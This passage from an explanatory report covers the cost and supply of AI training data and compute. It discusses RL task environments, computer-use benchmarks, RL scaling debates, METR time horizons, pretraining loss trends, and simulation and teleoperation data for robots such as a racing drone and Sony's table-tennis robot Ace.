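Mechanize and Greenblatt roughly agree on the number of attempts but disagree about the cost of each one. The reader's count assumes 100 updates with about 100 attempts each, so it applies to a single task only if the model is trained on that task at every update.

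The January prices of $200 to $2,000 were mostly below what Mechanize had forecast for August 2026, though that date was still seven months away. They fit Greenblatt's range better, except at the top. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's $2,400 figure when they warn that cheap tasks may waste compute, so their warning isn't independent evidence for that figure.

Greenblatt also disagreed with people who expected a sudden jump in ability once developers replaced their poor tasks with good ones. He thought that developers had been improving their tasks all along, and that this had already driven much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. He also thought that more effort on tasks would take effort away from other work that was nearly as useful. He still expected better tasks to matter a great deal, as one of the many advances needed to keep progress on its existing path. Any forecast of whether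 a shortage of tasks slows AI as a whole depends partly on how much a model gains from more reinforcement learning compute.

### Identical copies of the world

Fixing a program and ordering a product online both have results that are easy to check, but language models improved much faster at coding than at computer use, which means operating ordinary programs and websites by clicking and typing. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained the difference by arguing that a domain must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel, each from exactly the same starting point.

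A code repository meets this condition easily, because a thousand agents can each work on their own copy of the voucher program without affecting the others. They can't all practise buying the same item on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Even if Amazon allowed them in, some would place real orders. Prices and stock would also change between attempts, so it would be hard to tell whether an attempt failed because of the agent's choices or because the site had changed.

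Patel argues that models need so many attempts because they learn little from each one. People learn to use a new website after a few visits, so they don't need a thousand copies of it. He accepts that grindability is only part of the reason for the lag. Models' early training includes much less good visual material than text, and screenshots take up a lot of their limited memory.

Developers can get around the problem by building copies of the websites, which is what the $20,000 buys. Patel called this laborious, but he expected computer use to improve a great deal once AI could build accurate copies itself. He was much less hopeful about AI winning a court case, running a business or winning an election. Unlike a game of Dota 2, these can't be copied and run many times at high speed, and each result may take years.

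### Computer use in 2026

XLANG Lab's results supported Patel's description of slow progress. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a checked version of the original OSWorld test, in which a typical task takes a person about two minutes. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an old web portal, finds the right amount among messy receipts and responds to an email that arrives halfway through. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. An average task has about 27 checkpoints, so if errors were independent, an agent would have to pass each checkpoint about 97.5% of the time to complete half its tasks.

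Newer models have improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These appear to be partial-credit scores, so the right comparison is the 54.8%. They cover only the offline part of the test, as Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes, and the times are simulated.

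The same two models allow a rough comparison with coding:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | 37.3% | 57.9% |

The command-line scores come from Business Today's *OpenAI has announced GPT 6 Astra, says the “AGI era” has arrived*. Scores depend on how hard each test is, so the table can't show which skill is more advanced. But the computer-use score rose more than the score on one coding test and less than the score on the other, so a clear lag behind coding is no longer visible, at least at OpenAI.

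This is what Patel's argument predicts if developers now have enough copies to practise on, and they have been buying them. NDTV Profit's *Why Is Chat-GPT Maker OpenAI Buying Tens Of Thousands Of Apple Mac* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also buying tens of thousands of Apple desktop computers so that agents can practise on many machines at once, though neither company has confirmed the number. But the models improved in many other ways during the same months. Nobody has published a clean test, which would train one model twice with the same compute, once with many copied websites and once with few.

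The remaining mistakes suggest that a lack of copies was only part of the problem. In XLANG Lab's tests, the agents could operate the programs well enough, but they forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the work, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. More copies of simple websites would give agents little practice at these skills, because a two-minute task has few conditions to remember. Developers need longer tasks, which cost more to write and run.

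Clicking is also still a problem. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 steps and had graders check each step. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, against 83.4% on the original test, which checks only the final result. Some models still clicked in the wrong place or took irrelevant actions. Ellis (2026), in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, summarises a study released on November 27 that tested agents on phones as well as computers and found them significantly behind people on long tasks.

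Copies also leave out some of the difficulties of real websites. Patel and Kourabi describe agents that run into captchas (puzzles meant to keep programs out) and other blocks that appear unpredictably. Amazon blocks most AI agents and has sued Perplexity, whose agent shops there for its users. An agent that learns to shop on a copy may therefore be unable to use that skill on the real site.

### Tasks written by AI

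An AI system that could write good tasks by itself would remove most of the cost and much of the shortage. Simply asking a language model for a hard task works poorly. *AutoGym* (2026) found that a model of similar ability can often solve a task written in one pass, because the wording is complicated but the problem is easy. Many earlier systems also wrote the task before establishing that a solution existed.

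The more successful methods start from a known solution. SWE-smith takes working code and adds bugs, which is much easier than fixing them. A language model can therefore create bugs that it would struggle to fix, and the original code proves that a fix exists.

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, apply the same idea to planning. Their program generates a mathematical model of a decision problem, such as how much stock a warehouse should order each week, and solves it. A language model then turns the mathematics into a realistic setting, with tools for checking the stock and placing orders. The agent sees only the setting, while the grader compares its decisions with the solution. Because the setting and the grader come from the same model, the grader's standard for a good result always fits the setting.

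They made 3,300 environments this way for a few cents each. At $200 per task, the bottom of the January price range, the same number would have cost $660,000. Training the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on three families of these problems raised its average score on five families from 0.204 to 0.815. The model also improved on eight families it had not trained on, and on outside tests of using software tools, planning trips and running an online shop for a simulated year.

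This is evidence against Mechanize's prediction that developers would abandon automatically generated tasks, at least for a smaller model and for problems that have an exact solution. Most office work has no exact solution. For example, no solver can calculate the best reply to an annoyed customer, so the grader needs a rubric, which a person or a model has to write.

XLANG Lab tried using language models to generate task ideas for OSWorld 2.0, but the results often had unrealistic-looking input files, steps that had little to do with one another, and graders that didn't account for other valid solutions. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the final tasks. They first learned the software, then drafted tasks from online discussions, tutorials and their own work.

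AI was more useful for checking. A coding agent wrote tests for each grader, and leading models attempted the tasks so that people could search the results for loopholes and unexpected solutions. But two people also completed every task to confirm that it was possible and that the grader measured what the instruction asked for. Checking the grader against the instruction is the hardest part to automate, because a model that writes both may misunderstand the task the same way twice, and every automatic check will then pass.

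In September 2025 Greenblatt guessed that AI might be able to build high-quality environments mostly on its own in about three years. He reasoned that engineers take a few days to build a new kind of environment, so a model would have to complete a day's work reliably. The 2026 systems already write large numbers of tasks, but people designed the procedures and chose the kinds of problem. Snorkel divides the work similarly, with experts devising scenarios, tasks and rubrics while AI does much of the quality control. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that all useful training data will need both some human input and automation for the foreseeable future. Snorkel sells that combination, but XLANG Lab, which had no such product to sell, divided the work in much the same way.

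## Reasoning models: how much more reinforcement learning compute can buy

A developer with enough training tasks still has to pay for the model's attempts at them. For language models, this cost was small until late 2024, when it began to grow very quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI argued that the growth would soon have to slow. That October, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that even the remaining growth would improve models little. Models improved faster in 2026 than in 2025, so some of the reasoning behind these forecasts must have been wrong.

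### Two stages of training

Pretraining adjusts a language model's parameters over trillions of tokens of text so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on graded tasks. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. A reasoning model has learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of private reasoning before it answers, and every token in that chain uses inference compute.

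Developers publish little about the second stage, so Epoch AI pieced together estimates. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is the simplest case. Its training made 90 updates, each on 64 problems with 8 attempts per problem, and an attempt ran to about 10,000 tokens:

90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens.

At six FLOPs per parameter per token, a 14-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs for this, only four times as much as the $110 game agent used.

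| Model | RL compute (FLOPs) | Share of the base model's pretraining compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | 4 × 10^19 | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10^23 | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 | about 20% |

The Microsoft and Nvidia figures probably understate what a leading developer needs. Both companies first trained their models on reasoning written by other models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but a company building the world's strongest model has no stronger one to copy. OpenAI has disclosed only that o3, which came four months after o1, used ten times as much compute, which almost certainly refers to the reinforcement learning stage. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26 FLOPs in total, nearly all for pretraining.

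### Why tenfold jumps had to end

Reinforcement learning (RL) compute that grows tenfold every four months grows a thousandfold per year. Total training compute for the largest models was growing only about fourfold per year, and RL can't use more than the total. If the leading reasoning models of early 2025 used about as much RL compute as DeepSeek-R1, they used about 1/170 as much compute as the largest training runs. RL compute was growing about 250 times faster per year than the total, so it would have closed that gap in about 11 months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute.

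The slowdown matters because the accuracy of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in RL compute. A thousandfold increase per year gives three of these tenfold steps, while a fourfold increase gives 0.6. If nothing else changed, the yearly gain from RL compute would fall to a fifth of its previous size. Epoch AI expected the slowdown within perhaps a year and thought progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards.

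Epoch AI also listed reasons the forecast could be wrong in either direction. Developers might run out of suitable problems before they ran out of compute, and a shortage of problems has since pushed up spending on training tasks. The experiments needed to find good problems and settings might also cost far more than the main run. But progress could stay fast if most of it so far had come from better data and algorithms.

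### Ord's reading of two charts

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a pair of charts showing its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students. One plotted accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and covered a factor of 100. Ord read these values from them:

- With 100 times the inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%.
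- With 100 times the RL compute, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66%.

The second line is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases. A rise from 20% to 80% needs two tenfold increases in inference compute but about four in RL compute, or 10,000 times as much. In general, multiplying RL compute by R gives the same improvement as multiplying inference compute by √R.

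The figure of 10,000 is rounded. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart of o1 and o3 during training shows accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000-fold. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes about 7,400 times the compute. Ord's rule fits the data about as closely as the charts can be read.

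Two further comparisons support the rule less strongly. o3 used ten times the RL compute of o1 and matched its performance with about a third of the tokens, close to the predicted 1/√10. GPT-5 matched o3 with a third of the tokens on tests of software repair and science questions. That would fit the rule if GPT-5 had used ten times the RL compute of o3, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's RL compute.

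Poor returns hardly mattered while RL compute was tiny. Ord illustrates this by supposing that o1's reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of pretraining and o3's added 10%. Extending the same calculation gives this:

| RL compute relative to o1 | Equivalent increase in inference compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 |
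| 1,000 | 32 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 101 |

Going from o1 to o3 increased total training compute by only 9%, and achieving the same gain without that increase would have taken three times as many tokens on every request. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model used as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

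Ord also estimated how much RL compute it would take to match the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That leap took about 100 times the pretraining compute, which he equated with 1,000 times the inference compute and therefore 1,000,000 times the RL compute. For Grok 4, which trained on 200,000 GPUs, that would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs. He cites Jones's Hex experiments as one source for the conversion from pretraining to inference compute. In those experiments, though, each tenfold increase in training cut the search needed by a factor of 15. At that rate, the leap would equate to 225 times the inference compute and so about 50,000 times the RL compute, which is still far out of reach.

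He expected 10 or 100 times more RL compute to bring another jump or two beyond GPT-5, and then an end to cheap gains. Further progress would have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which the developer pays for at each use. By Epoch AI's estimates, tripling the tokens in every answer would have added about $5.4 billion to Anthropic's costs in 2025, more than the company spent on research compute.

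### One bit per attempt

Ord offered an explanation for the poor returns in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, every token of text gives the model something to learn from, about 3 bits of information per token once training is well under way. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model learns only whether a whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries

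−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

which is 1 bit at p = 50% and only 0.14 bits at p = 2%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, the gap is about 3 million.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord qualifies them. A grader that gives partial credit can provide more than one bit, and some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless comment on a website. He suggests that the shortage limits breadth more than depth, so RL makes models much better at what they practise but adds little elsewhere.

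Some evidence fits this. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI compared four measures, and all sped up except the one based on WeirdML, a machine-learning test. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that has not been the focus of recent reinforcement learning. However, the small model that Shen and colleagues trained on planning problems also improved on kinds of problem that were not in its training.

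### Falling prices and steeper curves

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agreed with Ord that harder tasks take more steps and that users pay for those steps every time. But the price of a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold per year, because developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, run them more efficiently on better chips, and teach them to reason in fewer words.

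Its main example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold in those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold per year. If a job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, at the fastest rate, tenfold per year, it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

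Both claims can be true, because Ord's is about the newest abilities and Epoch AI's is about old ones. A customer who always wants the strongest model keeps paying high prices, while one who needs the same task done pays less each year. Epoch AI adds that small models may do better on benchmarks than in real use, which would make the fall in price look larger than it is.

The other half of the reply is about the slope of the RL curve. Ord gets 10,000, the square of 100, only because the RL line in OpenAI's charts is half as steep as the inference line. If a better training method doubled the RL slope, 100 times the RL compute would improve performance as much as 100 times the inference compute, and most of his conclusion would no longer hold.

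Khatri and colleagues tested this kind of change under controlled conditions in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods and fitted an S-shaped curve of accuracy against compute for each method. With these curves, they could predict the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its earlier part. According to Epoch AI's reading of the results, the curve for their best recipe was more than twice as steep as the curve for GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, on comparable benchmarks.

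The experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so they don't establish the slope for a leading model. But they show that the slope depends on the method, whereas Ord assumed that a slope measured on OpenAI's first two generations of reasoning models would persist. An S-shaped curve also flattens near its top, so a steep slope in the middle is weak evidence of where the gains end.

### A time horizon of 27 hours

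The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, an independent group that tests AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and it had been doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold per year.

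In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The rise from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, which roughly agrees, though the change of tasks makes the comparison loose.

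The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At the current pace, going from 5 to 66 hours would take more than a year.

It is also disputed whether the horizon carries over to ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, in which the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR's tasks have results that a program or a clear rule can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Real work is messier, so this gap is what one would expect if much of the gain came from training on checkable tasks.

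Even with that discount, the horizon shows no sign of the slowdown that Epoch AI thought possible or the approaching end of cheap gains that Ord expected. The horizon alone isn't enough to identify the reason, because better pretraining, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can each raise it.

### Pretraining moves again

Ord had good grounds at the time for writing that pretraining had stalled. GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people, and its successor, GPT-5, used less pretraining compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offered another explanation, that developers had paused the growth of pretraining until they had more chips. A run of 10^27 FLOPs would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably far more, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work. Reinforcement learning could improve a model with less compute.

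In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures that bear directly on the question, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They give the loss of the company's base models, meaning the models after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured it on parts of its own code that the models had not trained on:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ,

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means that it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40%. The model that began producing major mathematical results had a loss of about 0.76, or 47%.

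METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, about seven times faster. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 would have taken five years at the old rate and takes less than nine months at the new one. Standard scaling laws predict the opposite, with each further reduction requiring more compute than the last.

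The long flat stretch supports part of Ord's account. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2's base model was hardly better than GPT-4's, which was almost three years older. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years must therefore have come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and tokens of different sizes are not equally hard to predict. But that change came in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026. Microsoft scored its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test, using the same tokens, and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The test therefore seems to work for models from outside OpenAI, though according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI concedes that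 the test set is small.

It is less clear how much of the break came from compute. OpenAI credits mostly long-term research and investment in compute, without separating the two, and to a lesser extent AI's own contribution. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that two years of delayed work arrived at once. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining, solved the problem with a model known as Spud around March 2026, and then used the chips that had accumulated. If this is right, the steep line is a one-time catch-up and should flatten when the backlog runs out. A few models over nine months are too little evidence to settle the question.

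Much of Ord's pessimism depended on the premise that scaling pretraining further would bring little improvement, which was wrong. He had concluded that developers might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, because he thought RL compute was the only kind of training compute left to scale. His estimate of how little additional RL compute improves models could still be accurate.

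Better pretraining has not shown up in every measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of ability, Epoch AI's and METR's, show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but not how well it reasons over thousands of them, which is the skill reinforcement learning mainly teaches. If so, a better base model needs further reinforcement learning before its gains appear in full.

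### The ceiling on RL compute

The part of Epoch AI's forecast based on arithmetic has held up. RL compute can't grow faster than total compute for long, and xAI's chart suggested that the two stages had become equal in size by July 2025, two months after the forecast. In late 2025 Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to the same point. The possible slowdown in progress did not follow, because RL compute was not the only input improving.

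How much recent progress still comes from reinforcement learning is disputed, and Anthropic is the clearest example. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR ruled out extra compute as the source and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public report.

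*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another reading. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and each company has had only one such speedup. Anthropic's may therefore be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later, which would explain why the two speedups are about the same size. A one-time gain also fits METR's finding on compute, if Anthropic moved compute it already had into reinforcement learning.

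The two explanations lead to different expectations about future progress. AI that helps with research should keep speeding it up, while a late switch to reinforcement learning happens only once. Deciding between them would require data on Anthropic's RL compute over time, which is not public.

### Paying at each use

Ord's warning about running costs has held up better than his view of pretraining, though only partly. He was right that long tasks use a lot of tokens. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output, when its time horizon was only about 1.5 hours. No advance since then has let a model do a day's work with a few thousand tokens.

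How much inference costs matters less than what work it replaces. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees with Ord, and a reader commenting on it proposes comparing how fast inference costs and time horizons double. If a task twice as long costs twice as much, the cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same, and the developer can charge more for the longer task. The cost burden Ord describes becomes serious only if costs grow faster than task length.

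Longer reasoning doesn't always cost more. Ord's charts came from a mathematics contest, where the model answers only once. On ARC-AGI-3, however, GPT-6 Astra's runs with its memory intact got cheaper with more reasoning, probably because it wasted fewer moves.

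## Robots: experience that accumulates in real time

A developer can give a language model more practice by starting another ten thousand containers, but giving a robot more practice at folding towels takes more robots and somebody to unfold the towels after each attempt. Robots practise in real time, so one robot would need 32 years to collect the 10 billion frames that the $110 game agent used.

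The need to gather experience in real time limits some robots more than others. A few equations describe how a small aircraft or a plastic ball moves, so engineers can write a simulator, train an agent in it for as long as they can afford, and copy the trained agent onto the real machine. Nobody has equally good equations for a wet sponge or a crumpled shirt, so robots that handle such things learn mostly from recordings, which are scarce.

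### Training in a simulator that is slightly wrong

Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, writes a simulator's prediction of the next moment as

x(t+1) = f_sim(x(t), u(t), e),

where x is the state (positions, speeds and so on), u is the action, and e lists physical quantities such as masses. The real robot follows a different function, f_real, and the mismatch between the two results is the sim-to-real gap. In Go the gap is zero. In robotics it never is, and trial and error favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including a grip that works only because the simulated friction is wrong.

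Developers usually deal with the gap between simulation and reality through domain randomisation, varying the simulated physics at random. Suppose an engineer measures a friction coefficient of 0.5 but could be off by 40%. At the start of each attempt, the training program draws a value between 0.3 and 0.7. An agent that succeeds across the whole range will probably succeed on the real surface too, as long as the true value lies inside it. The drawback is that the agent has to be more cautious, because its actions have to work at 0.3 as well as at 0.7.

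Training in simulation works very well for walking. According to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* (2026), nearly every company that makes humanoid robots teaches them to walk this way. The startup Skild trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it could still control a four-legged robot after engineers had sawn the legs in half. According to the newsletter Construction Physics (October 2026), OpenAI trained its robot hand for about 13,000 simulated years to solve a Rubik's Cube, and kept widening the range of random variations in the simulation during training.

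### A drone that beat three champions

In April 2025, a drone running software from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. The team's paper gives the dates as April 11 and 12, though Popular Science puts the race in November. A drone from the University of Zurich had beaten champions in 2022, but on a track its own team had designed, and changes in the lighting hurt its performance. In Abu Dhabi the organisers supplied the drones, each with one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and banned outside tracking systems.

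The Delft simulator consists of equations for the four rotors' thrust, drag and turning effect. As Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, write it, the drag in the forward direction is

D = −k₁ v (ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃ + ω₄) − k₂ v|v|,

where v is the forward speed, the ω's are the rotor speeds, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The team fitted such constants to recordings of fast flights. For some of the turning constants, it took off the propellers and threw the drone spinning through the air. In training, most versions of the agent met constants that varied by up to 40% or 50% from one attempt to the next. The main reward at each step was the distance by which the drone had come closer to the next gate, with penalties for crashing and for losing sight of the gate.

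The agent is a tiny network of about 10,000 parameters, with three layers of 64 neurons that turn 24 inputs, such as position and speed, into four motor commands. It runs 500 times a second on the drone's flight controller, so a second of flight takes roughly 10 million FLOPs, a hundredth of what the $110 game agent used on a single frame. Bahnam and colleagues don't report how long training took, but they trained several versions during the competition, so it can't have taken long.

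The drone flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.59 seconds in the semi-final, while the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds. None of the three champions has a finishing time in the races they lost to the drone, presumably because they crashed, and neither side has one in the final. The drone was clearly faster, but it is hard to tell from the tournament how a race without crashes would have gone.

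Faster versions crashed more often. One that took about 23 seconds completed 88% of its 43 flights. The version that won the separate time trial in about 17 seconds completed five of seven. Real finishing times closely matched the simulated average, but the simulator predicted crashes less well because it left out errors in the drone's estimate of its own position. Both of the faster version's crashes came from hard turns that overloaded the motion sensor. To prevent this, the team compared the sensor's readings with the simulator's equations during flight and used the equations when the two disagreed too much. All three flights with this change succeeded.

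### Ace, a table-tennis robot

Table tennis adds an opponent and a ball that can spin more than 160 times a second. Sony AI spent five years on a table tennis robot called Ace. It watches the ball with 12 cameras and responds in 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 milliseconds for elite players, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026).

In *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) filmed advanced players and concluded that the robot's racket had to reach 20 metres per second and complete a full swing every 0.8 seconds. No industrial robot on sale could do that over the required area, so Sony built an arm with eight joints. The team also wanted the simulated racket to be within 0.4 centimetres and about a sixth of a degree of the real one, because a larger error in the angle could move the ball's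 landing point by more than 10 centimetres. To get that close, they measured how each joint responds to a command, including the delay, and put the results into the simulator.

Ace learned its rally strokes by reinforcement learning in simulation, and Sony moved them to the robot without further training. But the simulation depended on real data. Simulated practice started from situations in recorded human games, according to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*. A network trained on real data also corrected the simulation's physics formulas. As Ace met stronger opponents, Sony found that the formulas overestimated air drag on very fast shots, so smashes that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality.

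In April 2025 Ace beat several elite players but could not outplay professionals. Sony then enlarged the networks, added shots from the recent matches to the training, corrected the physics and fitted stronger motors. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace won at least one match against seven of eight professionals between February and April 2026. Mukai and colleagues count eight of nine, probably because one player came twice. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires. In the other four, Ace won all its matches against Miyuu Kihara and Miu Hirano, half against one male professional and a third against another. Hirano thought it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

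Sony made all these changes together, so it's unclear which mattered most. Still, Ace shows that even with a good simulator, an agent can be limited by a lack of data from real opponents. Sony could get more simulated practice by using more compute, but it could only learn how professionals hit the ball by inviting them to play.

### Where simulators stop helping

Handling objects is harder to learn in simulation than flying or walking, because contact depends on friction, shape and softness, and because random attempts rarely succeed. Understanding AI describes a 2017 attempt to teach a simulated robot hand to hammer a nail. With a reward only for success, the hand never learned. With rewards for intermediate steps such as touching and lifting the hammer, it learned in 50 hours but held the hammer awkwardly, partly because the simulator's friction was slightly wrong. With 25 human demonstrations,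 it learned in about six hours and used a better grip.

Some researchers think that enough variety in simulation can make up for its differences from the real world. A group at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 different scenes, and its model could then put an apple on a plate with a real robot arm. The group didn't try tasks such as inserting a peg in a hole, folding cloth or pouring, and calls them an open challenge. The experiment therefore supports using simulation for rigid objects, but most household tasks are harder.

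### Recording people and robots

In remote operation, a person drives the robot through the task while it records its cameras, joint positions and motor commands, so the recordings match the robot exactly. Their cost fell from about $340 an hour in early 2024 to $118 in March 2026, according to an industry estimate in Tech Times' *The Data Drought* (2026). Equipment is now a smaller obstacle. Matthias Plappert, who worked on OpenAI's robot hand, built a desk-sized setup with an industrial arm, two cameras and remote controls for under €5,000, about a tenth of what a comparable one cost around 2019 (*Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk*, 2026). But the operator's time doesn't get cheaper in the same way, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful, according to Construction Physics. Operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate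 work clumsy.

Collecting robot data at scale requires many robots and operators. To train its RT-1 model, Google ran 13 robots for 17 months and collected 130,000 recordings, or about 19 per robot per day. Companies now run warehouses full of operators with joysticks, which Jacobs calls "arm farms" in *AI has read everything on the internet*. Davison reports in *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that the data company Scale AI says it collected more than 100,000 hours in one year, partly from robots that worked on their own. At $118 an hour, 100,000 hours would cost about $12 million.

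People can record training data without a robot by doing ordinary tasks in gloves or exoskeletons that track their movements and make them move as a robot would. In *Scaling Blind*, the newsletter writer varunnair191587 describes a glove from the robotics company Sunday that records the wearer's actions directly, including signals that nobody could add later by labelling the footage.

Video needs even less equipment. Workers strap a camera to their heads and film themselves washing up or folding towels. Yang (2026) reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that the data company Micro1 has about 4,000 people in 71 countries who send in more than 160,000 hours of footage a month. Another company finds only about half its footage usable. O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that in November 2026 Nvidia released 100,000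 hours of first-person recordings with tracked head and hand movements, a tenth of its collection.

Such video is not cheap once it has been prepared for training. An unnamed expert cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) puts recording at about 100 yuan an hour and preparation at 500 to 700 yuan. At seven yuan to the dollar, the total is $85 to $115, almost as much as remote operation. The comparison is loose because the expert was describing the Chinese market and footage made to a customer's order. Suppliers are still doing well. One, Maxinsights, increased its yearly revenue from $1 million to $250 million within a year, according to TMTPost's *对话Maxinsights* (2026).

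Like the Minecraft videos, these recordings lack the commands behind each movement. Nvidia includes hand tracking, which supplies the movement, but neither the tracking nor the video shows how hard a hand squeezes. varunnair191587 also describes a study in which models trained first on human video did worse than models trained first on robot data, until the researchers recovered a signal that their processing had lost.

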